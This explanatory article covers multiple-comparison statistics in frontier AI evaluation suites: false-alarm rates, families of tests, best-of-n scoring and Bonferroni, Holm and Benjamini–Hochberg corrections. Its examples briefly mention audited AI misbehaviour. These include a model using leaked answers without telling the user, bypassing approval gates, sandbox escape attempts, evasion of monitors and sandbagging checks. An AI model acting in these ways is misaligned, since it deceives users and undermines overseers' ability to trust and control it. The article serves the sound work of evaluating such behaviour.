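# Multiple comparisons in frontier AI evaluation suites

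## Why a large evaluation suite produces alarms by chance

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test each new model before releasing it. Each test, called an evaluation, consists of a set of tasks or questions and a way of scoring the model's performance, and it yields one or more numbers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work toward a biological weapon. Other evaluations test behaviour, such as whether the model lies about finished work or agrees to help a user commit fraud. The evaluation suite is all the evaluations that the developer and its outside partners run on one model before or around its release.

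The developer then reports the results in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes these cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, tested and deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

Many evaluations have a threshold beyond which the developer treats a score as worrying. On two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as a notable capability. Mythos 5.1 crossed both thresholds, one of them narrowly, with scores of 0.81 and 0.87. Developers also set broader thresholds in their published safety frameworks, which they describe in words rather than as scores. A model crosses one of these if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical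 or biological weapon. Scores on individual evaluations are evidence about whether a model has crossed these broader thresholds.

The mildest response to a worrying result is more testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment, and they may choose to test too many models in depth because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra round of tests. A worrying result can also lead a developer to add safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain requests, or to delay a release until a second assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable. It can also change the developer's stated view of the risk. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it) from "very low" to "low", although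 a set of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations prompted that change, not a score. All of these actions take time or money, so it matters whether a worrying result reflects the model or chance.

### One evaluation with 400 trials

Suppose an evaluation gives each of two models 400 opportunities to falsely claim that it has finished a task. The older model does so 40 times (10%) and the new model 60 times (15%). Has the behaviour got worse?

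A difference in scores does not necessarily mean that one model is more prone to making false claims than another. Language models respond differently from one run to the next, and 400 scenarios are only a sample of the situations a model might face, so two equally prone models would rarely get exactly the same score.

Statisticians handle this by starting from a null hypothesis, here that both models have the same underlying rate. They then compute a p-value, which *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* defines as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, given that the null hypothesis is true. For 40 against 60 out of 400, the p-value is about 0.03. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap of five points or more in either direction would turn up in about 3 comparisons out of 100. This does not mean there is a 3% probability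 that the rates are the same, because the calculation already assumes they are.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a cut-off, α, which is usually 0.05. This cut-off also sets the rate of false positives. If researchers repeatedly compare two identical models with α at 0.05, about 5% of the comparisons will be significant by chance. Half of these false positives will make the new model look better. The other half, about 2.5% of all comparisons, will be false alarms, which make the new model look worse when it is not.

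A 95% confidence interval gives much the same information as a range. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about 11.5% to 18.5% for the new model and from about 7% to 13% for the old model. The interval for the difference between them runs from 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points, which excludes zero and so agrees with the p-value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how people read statistics, reports that people who see intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect exists or doesn't, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

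The opposite error is a miss, a real problem that the test does not flag. Power is the probability that a test flags a real effect of a given size, so the chance of a miss is one minus the power. Power depends heavily on the number of trials. If the true rate is 10% for the old model and 15% for the new one, an evaluation with 400 trials per model detects the difference only about 57% of the time. With 1,600 trials per model, it detects the difference about 99% of the time. If the new model's true rate is 13%, an evaluation with 400 trials per model detects the rise only about one time in four.

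Running more trials in an evaluation does not change its rate of false alarms, which is set by α. It makes the false alarms smaller, because a smaller gap is enough for statistical significance.

### Counting the comparisons in one release

Developers rely on more than one evaluation when they release a frontier model, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrates this, and its metrics are easy to count because it lists the behavioural ones individually. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is the general release, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that a successor followed on 9 November.

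The metrics come from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI model acts as the investigator. The investigator receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and tries to draw out revealing behaviour from the model under study. It can write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), play the user, invent tools and their outputs, give the model access to a real but isolated computer, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. The two investigators were Claude Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it without safeguards. Each ran the conversation scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 investigations per audited model.

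Mythos 5 also acted as the judge. It scored each transcript, whatever its topic, on a scale up to 10 for every metric that could possibly apply. A conversation about personal finance, for example, was scored for both harmful sexual content and political propaganda. Anthropic points out that the absolute scores therefore mean little. The average score for "fraud" depends on how many of the 2,100 scenarios offered an opportunity for fraud. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so nearly everything a reader can learn from the audit is a comparison.

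The card groups the metrics into seven lists.

| Group of metrics | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse | 20 | Accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation |
| Inappropriate uncooperative behaviour | 3 | Ignoring explicit constraints |
| Misleading users | 8 | False claims of completion |
| Concerning behaviour at the model's own initiative | 10 | Bypassing a human approval gate |
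| Factors bearing on the reliability of the assessment | 6 | Illegible thinking |
| Character traits | 10 | Warmth |
| Out-of-scope cyberoffence and related behaviour | 3 | Attempts to escape a sandbox |
| Total | 60 | |

Anthropic reports each average score with a 95% confidence interval, and the accompanying text compares Mythos 5.1 with three earlier models in particular: Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Across sixty metrics, that makes 180 comparisons. Ranking the older models against each other as well takes more. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that technical reports usually show several models side by side, while the standard statistical tools suit a comparison of two. Testing every pair among K models takes K(K−1)/2 tests, so four models need six tests per metric, or 360 across the audit.

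The audit is only one part of one chapter. The chapter on model welfare takes seven more entries from the same kind of audit, three of which pair a positive with a negative version of a trait. A smaller audit of about 720 scenarios repeats some of the metrics with the product's safeguards switched on. Other evaluations cover biology, cybersecurity, child safety, political bias, resistance to malicious instructions and general capability. Anthropic also tests several snapshots, versions of the model saved at different points in training, and each one adds more scores that could shift by chance. Other developers work on a similar scale. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for jailbreaks, hallucinations, obedience to warnings, deception about a broken search tool and the evasion of monitors, among many others.

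### How many false alarms to expect

Take the simplest case. A developer compares a new model with one predecessor on 60 metrics, tests each difference at the 5% level, and in truth nothing has changed on any of them. The expected number of false positives is the number of tests m multiplied by α:

m × α = 60 × 0.05 = 3

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic rewriting of model instructions, happens to use exactly this sum, with 60 tests, as its illustration of the problem. On average half of the three, 1.5, will point in the worse direction. (A few metrics, such as the one for adherence to causal decision theory, have no obvious worse direction. The sum ignores this.)

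The probability of at least one false positive takes one more step. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m of them avoid it with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − (1 − α)^m

This grows faster than most people would guess. At the 5% level, *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives 9.75% for two tests, 22.62% for five and 40.13% for ten. With 60 it is about 95%. To count only false alarms, the results that make the new model look worse, set α to 0.025:

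1 − 0.975^60 ≈ 0.78

A new model that is no worse than its predecessor in any respect therefore has a 78% chance of showing at least one statistically significant regression. It has about a 34% chance of showing exactly one, 25% of showing two, and 19% of showing three or more. It has only a 22% chance of showing none, though a reader might take that for the normal result of a harmless update.

The 78% figure assumes that the 60 metrics are independent, but they are not, because the judge scores the same transcripts on all of them. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) gives bounds under which the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% if the dependence is strong enough. The expected counts of 3 and 1.5 hold whether or not the metrics are independent.

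The calculation also assumes that no behaviour has really changed, which is unlikely for a new model. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that 5% is the expected share of false positives only if every null hypothesis is true, and real sets of tests contain an unknown mixture of true and false ones. If 20 of the 60 behaviours have truly shifted, only the other 40 can produce false positives, and the expected number falls from three to two. For the same reason, the 95% and the 78% are not probabilities that a given finding is wrong. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* applies the formula to medical reviews with up to 67 tests each (the same number as the audit, if its seven welfare entries are included) and gets 97% for the largest. It cautions that such values measure exposure to the problem,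 not the chance that a published conclusion is false.

The arithmetic assumes that somebody tests each difference at the 5% level, but people reading a bar chart with error bars usually apply a different rule. Some count a difference only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. For two independent scores with intervals of equal width, this corresponds to a test at about the 0.6% level, so comparing two identical models on 60 metrics would produce a third of a false positive on average. This rule would also dismiss the example of 10% against 15%, where the intervals overlap although the p-value is 0.03. Other readers check whether the old model's score falls outside the new model's interval. This ignores the uncertainty in the old score and amounts to a test at about the 17% level, with ten false positives expected among the 60 metrics, five of which would look like regressions.

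### When every alarm can be noise

Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Opus 5 on a number of audit metrics. Anthropic names overall misaligned behaviour, cooperation with misuse, acceptance of unverifiable authorisation, susceptibility to words put in the model's mouth, bypassing of approval gates, and both illegible and unfaithful thinking. It calls nearly all of these differences slight. A reader who understands multiple comparisons will expect one or two statistically significant regressions by chance alone, and will be tempted to attribute any particular one to chance.

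Knowing that chance produces some false alarms becomes dangerous when people use it to dismiss a particular alarm. The expected number of false alarms applies to the suite as a whole and doesn't identify which alarms are false. People could say "it's probably noise" equally well about the regression in approval gates and the regression in illegible thinking, even if both were real.

The chance that a flagged result is noise depends on how many behaviours have truly got worse, which nobody knows beforehand. Suppose ten of the 60 have, the other 50 are unchanged, and the audit has 57% power against each real change, as in the 400-trial example. The audit will then flag about 5.7 real regressions and 1.25 false ones on average, so dismissing a flag as noise will be wrong roughly four times in five. If only two behaviours have got worse, the expected flags are about 1.1 real and 1.45 false, so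 a flag is slightly more likely to be noise than a real regression.

Results that fall short of significance are even easier to attribute to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". The difference may well be due to chance, but the margin of error is wide when there are few trials, so a real decline could also fall within it. The Fable 5.1 card has a clearer example. On coding tasks where the answer had leaked into the files, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models. Anthropic explains that these differences are not statistically significant "due to the small sample size", and the card's key findings describe the model's rates of doing this as "similar to previous models".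 The rates may be similar, but the lack of a significant difference in a small sample is weak evidence of that. In one other instance, the card omitted an audit observation on the grounds that it was within noise.

Small changes can also go unremarked from one release to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the biology results for the next model in the series and found modest improvement throughout. Mowshowitz agreed that this improvement had probably not pushed the model past Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but doubted that the method would catch a step change in advance.

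A developer can check whether an alarm was noise by rerunning the same evaluation on new scenarios at the same significance level. If the alarm came from chance, the rerun has a one in forty chance of raising it again. If the regression is real, that chance is 57% at the power assumed here, so one rerun without an alarm does not rule out a regression.

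## Which results count as one family of comparisons

The 78% chance of at least one false regression depends on the choice to count 60 comparisons, one for each metric in a single audit, measured against one earlier model. The chance would have been 18% if only the eight metrics on misleading users were counted. It would have been about 99% for all 180 comparisons with three earlier models, if they were independent.

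A family is the set of comparisons over which statisticians count errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires first deciding how large the family is, and the scores don't determine its size.

### One alarm and five possible families

Suppose a developer makes 60 comparisons between a new model and its predecessor, ten of them in biology. The developer runs one biology test under three settings, and under one of these the new model does worse, with a p-value of 0.004 (counting only differences in the worrying direction). Nothing else in the release looks unusual. If the model had not changed at all, how often would a result at least this extreme turn up by chance? Assuming independent comparisons, the answer depends on where one looks:

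| Family | Comparisons | Chance of at least one such result |
|---|---|---|
| This test under this setting | 1 | 0.4% |
| This test under all three settings | 3 | 1.2% |
| All biology comparisons | 10 | 3.9% |
| The whole release | 60 | 21% |
| Six such releases in a year | 360 | 76% |

At the usual 5% cut-off, the alarm is significant in the first three rows but not in the last two, although the model and its score are the same in all five rows.

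Each choice of family has a reason behind it. The three settings use the same questions, so they amount to three attempts at one measurement. Biology is a natural unit because developers judge risk by domain. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reaches separate conclusions on chemical and biological weapons and on autonomy. A release can be a family because the developer approves it or holds it back as a whole. A year of releases can be one because anyone who follows them all will come across the false alarms from every release.

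If the family is defined broadly, though, the developer could make the biology alarm insignificant by adding fifty tests of political bias and warmth. Those tests carry no information about biology, so they shouldn't affect a decision about biology safeguards.

### The family follows from the claim

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, starts instead from the claim a researcher wants to make. The example is a study of whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, with one test per subject. A researcher who claims a difference on at least one subject has three chances to be wrong. With α at 0.05, the family-wise error rate is 14.3%, so that claim needs a correction. A researcher who claims a difference on biology is relying on only one test. The error rate for that claim is 5%, and it would stay at 5% even if the researcher made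 millions of other claims. Twenty such claims have a 64% chance of including at least one false positive, but this doesn't make any one of them less reliable.

Rubin mainly objects to researchers who mix the two by tightening the cut-off as if they were making a claim about the whole family, then reporting the results one by one. They lose power because of a correction their claims didn't require. The opposite mistake is to read too much into a joint test, which supports only the claim that at least one of the comparisons differs and doesn't identify which.

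In the table, "this biology score got worse" belongs with the first row and "some biology score got worse" with the third, and the alarm supports both. "The new model is worse in some respect" belongs with the fourth row, and the alarm does not support it. The first claim implies the last, but people arrive at them differently. Someone who asks whether the model is worse in some respect would have accepted an alarm on any of the 60 comparisons as proof, and so had 60 chances of a false alarm.

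Most readers of a system card scan the results for whatever stands out instead of looking for one particular test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) extends the individual argument even to tests that researchers run and never report, arguing that the error rate for each separate hypothesis remains α. That is true, but a reader who hears only about the alarms needs to know what share of them is false, and that depends on how many tests could have raised one. For evaluation suites, it seems sensible to treat a test individually if somebody singled it out in advance, and to treat the whole list as one family if somebody found the alarm by scanning it. By this standard, a virology test with a published threshold is treated individually, while most of the 60 audit metrics, which are useful mainly for comparing models, are treated as part of a family.

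Rubin adds that these error rates account only for sampling error. A faulty grader can produce a false positive with a tiny p-value in a family of any size.

Some claims require every test to agree. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used four tests of laboratory skills from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, and set the threshold at human level on all four. Opus 4 reached that level on three. Adding tests to such a rule cannot produce more false alarms, because one lucky result is never enough to meet the threshold, but each added test is another chance to miss a real danger.

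The wording of a threshold can turn an "at least one" claim into an "all" claim. One evaluation tests whether a model can design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that get past the screening at DNA-synthesis companies. In 2025 Anthropic treated the threshold as reached if a model fully succeeded on at least one pathogen. In September 2026 even the lower of two concern levels required success on all ten, and Mythos 5.1, which succeeded on one, stayed below it. The two versions differ in other details, so one success might not have crossed the older threshold. If a model has an independent 10% chance of success on each pathogen, it has a 65% chance of succeeding on at least one and a one in ten billion chance of succeeding on all ten.

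### Comparisons that readers do not see

System cards usually give one score per model for each evaluation. Behind that score there may be many others.

Testing several snapshots of a model is one source of multiple comparisons. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots with full safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final candidates. It generally ran every evaluation on each snapshot, with and without extended thinking where possible. Five snapshots and two thinking settings would produce ten scores per evaluation. The system card reports the final model's scores unless otherwise noted.

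Later cards use snapshots differently. Several of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals tended to lower the scores, although another passage in Anthropic's card lists the final snapshot for every evaluation in that chapter. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a check for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of four snapshots: two partly trained, the final one, and a helpful-only one. Pooling the transcripts gives one result instead of the four that separate reporting would have given.

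Developers also try out prompts and tools. For Opus 4, Anthropic studied failures and wrote new prompts to address them. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how much such choices can change a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, different prompts and randomness settings gave one open model average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, the standard error is about three points, so chance alone could produce that range, but a developer who kept the best setting would still report 80%.

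Splitting results into subgroups can change the conclusion. In the 2025 card, Anthropic reports how often models responded harmlessly to clearly harmful requests. Overall, Opus 4 with its release safeguards did so 98.76% of the time and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 98.96% of the time, a difference Anthropic describes as well within the margin of error. Without extended thinking, Opus 4 was slightly ahead, at 98.39% against 98.27%. With extended thinking it was behind, at 99.13% (± 0.24) against 99.65% (± 0.13), which means it gave more than twice as many harmful responses. If those margins are 95% intervals, the p-value for that gap is about 0.0002, so the difference is probably real even though it doesn't show in the pooled figures. But Anthropic also ran these tests in several languages and on many topics, and anyone who split the results in every possible way would find some gaps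 that were due to chance.

Whether a result counts as a regression or an improvement also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On overall misaligned behaviour in the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, above Opus 5 (0.55) and below Mythos 5 (0.59). Anthropic had recently updated the software for that test. The old version had scored Opus 5 at 0.59 and Mythos 5 at 0.56, the reverse of their current order. All of these virology scores are far above the test's threshold of 0.221, so the choice of earlier model affects only the comparison between models.

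Finally, a developer who tests a model throughout training has repeated chances to get a false alarm. If an analyst checks accumulating results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. Foo and Chang (2026) studied this problem in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, for medical risk models that doctors update as more patients arrive. In their simulations, intervals designed for a single look fell short of their stated coverage when the analyst looked repeatedly. Wider intervals, which spread the permitted error over all the planned looks, restored it. This coverage is guaranteed only if the analyst fixes the schedule of looks in advance.

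Snapshots add a complication because the model changes between tests. If a worrying result appears halfway through training and is gone by the end, it may have been a false alarm, or later training may have removed a real problem. Retesting the saved snapshot can help distinguish the two.

### Forking paths

Somebody made all these hidden comparisons, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when the analyst runs only one test.

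T(y; φ) denotes a test whose details are chosen in advance, where y is the data and φ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which outcome to examine. An analyst who goes fishing runs many tests with different φ and reports the best. More innocently, an analyst may run only one test but pick its details after seeing the data, which is written T(y; φ(y)). A p-value depends on what the analyst would have done with other data. If other data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test, the p-value calculated for one fixed test is wrong.

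One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of men's upper-body strength and views on redistributing wealth. The expected pattern was not significant among American subjects when the researchers used the same questions as in Denmark. It became significant after they removed two questions that had proved unreliable in the American sample. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions still depended on the data.

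In AI testing, the same problem might arise when a new model falsely claims to have completed tasks more often than the old one. Staff read the transcripts, notice that a tenth of the scenarios had broken tools, and drop those scenarios, after which the rise is no longer significant. Dropping them is defensible, but if the two models had scored the same, nobody would have looked for broken tools, and faulty scenarios that concealed a real rise would have stayed in. Psychologists usually hope for a significant result, so their forking paths tend to produce false positives. A result that raises no alarm is often more convenient for an AI developer, so the same flexibility is more likely to produce misses. Explanations that a developer devises after a result crosses a threshold carry this risk.

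*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how many ways there are to test a single question. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions varied in model family, system prompt, the distance and presentation of the anchor, the question, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check. Trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and published papers usually omit the versions that researchers abandoned.

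No correction formula can deal with forking paths directly, because nobody can count the tests that analysts would have run on data they never saw. Vaccaro proposes fixing the analysis in advance, which avoids the need to count these tests.

### Taking the best of several scores

If a developer runs an evaluation several times and keeps the highest score, the reported score goes up even though the model is the same. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of five 1.16, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of 30 about 2.0.

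If a model averages 0.75 on a test, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, a single run has a 16% chance of crossing a threshold of 0.80. The best of five runs has a 58% chance of crossing it and scores 0.81 on average.

The 2025 card for Opus 4 contains many ways of combining attempts:

| Evaluation | How Anthropic combined attempts | Opus 4 result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Highest of five | 0.83 | 0.80 |
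| Long virology task 2 | Pass@5, highest across snapshots | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Creative biology | Mean | 0.45 | None; compared with an earlier model's 0.41 |
| Difficult software problems | Average of ten runs | 16.6 of 42 solved | More than half |
| Removing duplicate data | Share of trials above a set quality | 15 of 46 | 20% |
| Speeding up low-level code | Best run | About 73 times faster | 4 to 100 times, by variant |

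(Pass@5 usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.) Any of these can be fair, as long as the threshold was set for the same kind of score and the earlier models got the same treatment. On the second virology task, Anthropic notes that the scores for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are the highest across various snapshots. The note doesn't mention the older Sonnet 3.7. If that model's score came from a single version, the comparison exaggerates the progress from Sonnet 3.7 to the newer models.

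The creative biology test shows how large the effect can be. Its questions are about how to engineer harmless biological systems in unusual ways, as a weak proxy for the ability to develop novel weapons. Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 (± 0.08), which rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. For Sonnet 4, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.74. The best of 30 complete runs by Opus 4 would be much closer to 0.45, because each run includes unlucky answers that partly cancel out the lucky ones. Choosing the best answer to each question removes those unlucky answers.

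Anthropic considers the mean a more faithful measure here because the answers are hard to verify, so an adversary would not know which of the 30 was right. Opus 4's mean was comparable to Sonnet 3.7's (0.41 ± 0.1), which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase in capability.

A maximum is the right measure when an attacker can recognise success. A hacker who runs an attack program can see whether it worked, and can keep asking the model for new ones until one does. If the model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, an attacker with 30 attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success, and an attacker with 200 has a 98% chance. Reporting only the 2% could give false assurance that the model is below a danger level. The number of attempts in the test should therefore match the number a real attacker could make. Many cases fall between being able to check every attempt and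 being able to check none. A biologist could check an answer in a laboratory, but each check takes time and money, so the relevant number of attempts may be three or four.

The highest score across snapshots has a separate justification. A snapshot that refuses to answer or uses its tools badly will score below its true capability, so the highest score may be the most accurate. Anthropic observed that some Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 snapshots did better on weapons evaluations and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. To be conservative, it included every snapshot's scores in the report for its chief executive, board and other decision-makers. This makes missing a dangerous capability less likely but a false alarm more likely. Reporting all the scores is better than reporting only the highest, because decision-makers can see whether one snapshot scored far above the rest or several scored about as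 high.

### Correlated tests and the effective number of tests

Two metrics that always rise and fall together provide only one chance of a false alarm. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would have the same family-wise error rate as the actual, correlated tests. Suppose the 60 audit metrics consisted of ten groups of six, and the metrics in each group always gave the same result. The effective number would be ten, and the chance of at least one false regression would fall from 78% to 22%.

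The expected number of false regressions would still be 1.5, but they would occur in batches. Most harmless releases would show none, and an unlucky one would show at least six. A reader who took them for separate findings would be badly misled.

Several groups have recently measured how many independent signals AI benchmarks carry. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a quantity called effective dimensionality. They break the variation in models' scores down into uncorrelated directions and calculate the share λ of the total variation that lies along each one. The effective dimensionality is

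1 / Σλ²

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and K if it is spread equally over K directions. For two standardised scores with correlation r, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + r²), which is 2 when r = 0 and 1.04 when r = 0.96.

Sha and Zhao found that last correlation between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Both belong to the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across 4,576 models. A leaderboard that tests how well models use software functions has 20 categories and an effective dimensionality of 1.5. Sha and Zhao treat these dimensionality figures as upper bounds because their method overestimates dimensionality when the data consist of passes and failures.

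Broader collections contain more distinct signals, but still far fewer signals than benchmarks. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality of 7.1 for 31 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, knowledge and writing, across 49 frontier models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a simpler method on 54 benchmarks. It starts with the benchmark least correlated with the others and keeps adding the one that overlaps least with those already in the set. Once the set had 12 benchmarks, every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of them. This is a loose standard for overlap, since two scores with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variation.

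These numbers should not go straight into the formula for the family-wise error rate, because they reflect correlation across models, which arises largely because a strong model tends to do well on everything. False alarms come from chance variation in the comparison of two particular models. Two benchmarks with entirely different questions can rank models almost identically and still have independent chance errors, so 31 such benchmarks give 31 chances of a false alarm, not seven. The reverse can happen in the audit, where the same judge scores the same transcripts on every metric. A few odd conversations could shift the scores for fraud, deception and recklessness together, even if those behaviours are unrelated across models. A developer could estimate the effective number for its own audit by repeatedly drawing random samples of the scenarios, recalculating all 60 differences each time,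 and checking which ones move together.

Correlation across models is more useful for judging how much evidence a set of results provides. A decline on four near-identical benchmarks is evidence about one ability. Overlapping benchmarks can still add information, however. Lin and Lin (2026) point out in *Balance of Benchmarks* that a new test of the same ability supplies a fresh measurement, while listing the same result twice only gives it extra weight. They collected developers' published scores on 148 benchmarks for 354 model configurations. Using the full collection instead of ten selected benchmarks improved predictions of how models would rank on held-out benchmarks, with the average rank correlation rising by about 0.035. Only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations had a score, so many pairs of benchmarks have little data from which to estimate a correlation.

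## Standard corrections and their effect on an evaluation suite

After deciding which comparisons belong to one family, a developer still has to choose how small a p-value must be for a result to count as an alarm. There are several standard rules for setting this threshold. They limit different kinds of error, and the same scores can produce four alarms under one rule and none under another.

### Two error rates

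Let R be the number of results in a family that a procedure flags as positive, and V the number of those that are false. In this notation, the family-wise error rate is:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate concerns the share of flagged results that are false. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define this share as V / max(R, 1), which makes it zero when the procedure flags nothing. The false discovery rate is its expected value:

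FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

If a developer keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% for each release, at most one release in 20 will contain any false positives in the long run. If it keeps the false discovery rate at 5%, the share of flagged changes that are false will average at most 5% over many releases, but it can vary widely between them. For example, a procedure would meet the limit if it flagged only real changes in 19 of every 20 releases and only false ones in the other.

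When no behaviour has changed, every flagged result is false, so the two rates are equal. They differ when a family contains many real changes. Suppose a correction that holds the false discovery rate at 5% flags 80 results in a large family. About four of the 80 may be false, and the correction does not identify which.

Neither rate limits misses. A procedure that never flags anything has a family-wise error rate of zero and a false discovery rate of zero.

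### Twenty evaluations, four procedures

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 evaluations. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the new model scored worse on all five of those evaluations. The other 15 p-values are above 0.05. Without correction, the developer would report five regressions.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, m. With 20 tests the cut-off is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and only the first result passes. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so 20 tests that each have a 0.25% chance of a false positive have at most a 5% chance of producing one or more. This bound holds however strongly the tests depend on one another.

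Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer results. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m−1), and in general the k-th with α/(m−k+1).
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and flag only those before it.

Holm's procedure also flags one result in the example, because 0.001 is below the first cut-off of 0.0025 but 0.004 is above the second, 0.05/19 = 0.0026. The cut-off can safely loosen because each earlier rejection was either correct or already an error. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before its first mistake, the procedure has rejected only false nulls, so it has made at most m − m₀ rejections. The cut-off at the first mistake is therefore at most α/m₀, and by the Bonferroni argument the chance that any true null has a p-value below that is at most α. *Code-Anchored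 Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, applies Holm's procedure separately to families of 5, 10 and 15 tests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below kα/m, then flags the first k results, including any whose p-value exceeds the cut-off for its own rank. In effect, it estimates the share of false positives in each possible list. If the developer flagged everything at or below 0.009, it could expect about 20 × 0.009 = 0.18 false positives in a list of four, or 4.5%. If it raised the threshold to 0.03, it could expect about 0.6 in a list of five, or 12%. The procedure chooses the longest list whose estimate is within 5%, which here has four results.

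That guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that chance tends to move their results in the same direction. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works without this condition, but it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 tests. The first result would then need a p-value of 0.0007 or less, and the procedure flags nothing.

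| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |
| Results flagged | 5 if uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

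The same data could therefore yield five, four, one or no regressions, depending on the procedure. Each count is correct for the error rate its procedure controls, but a developer that chose the procedure after seeing the p-values could pick the count it preferred.

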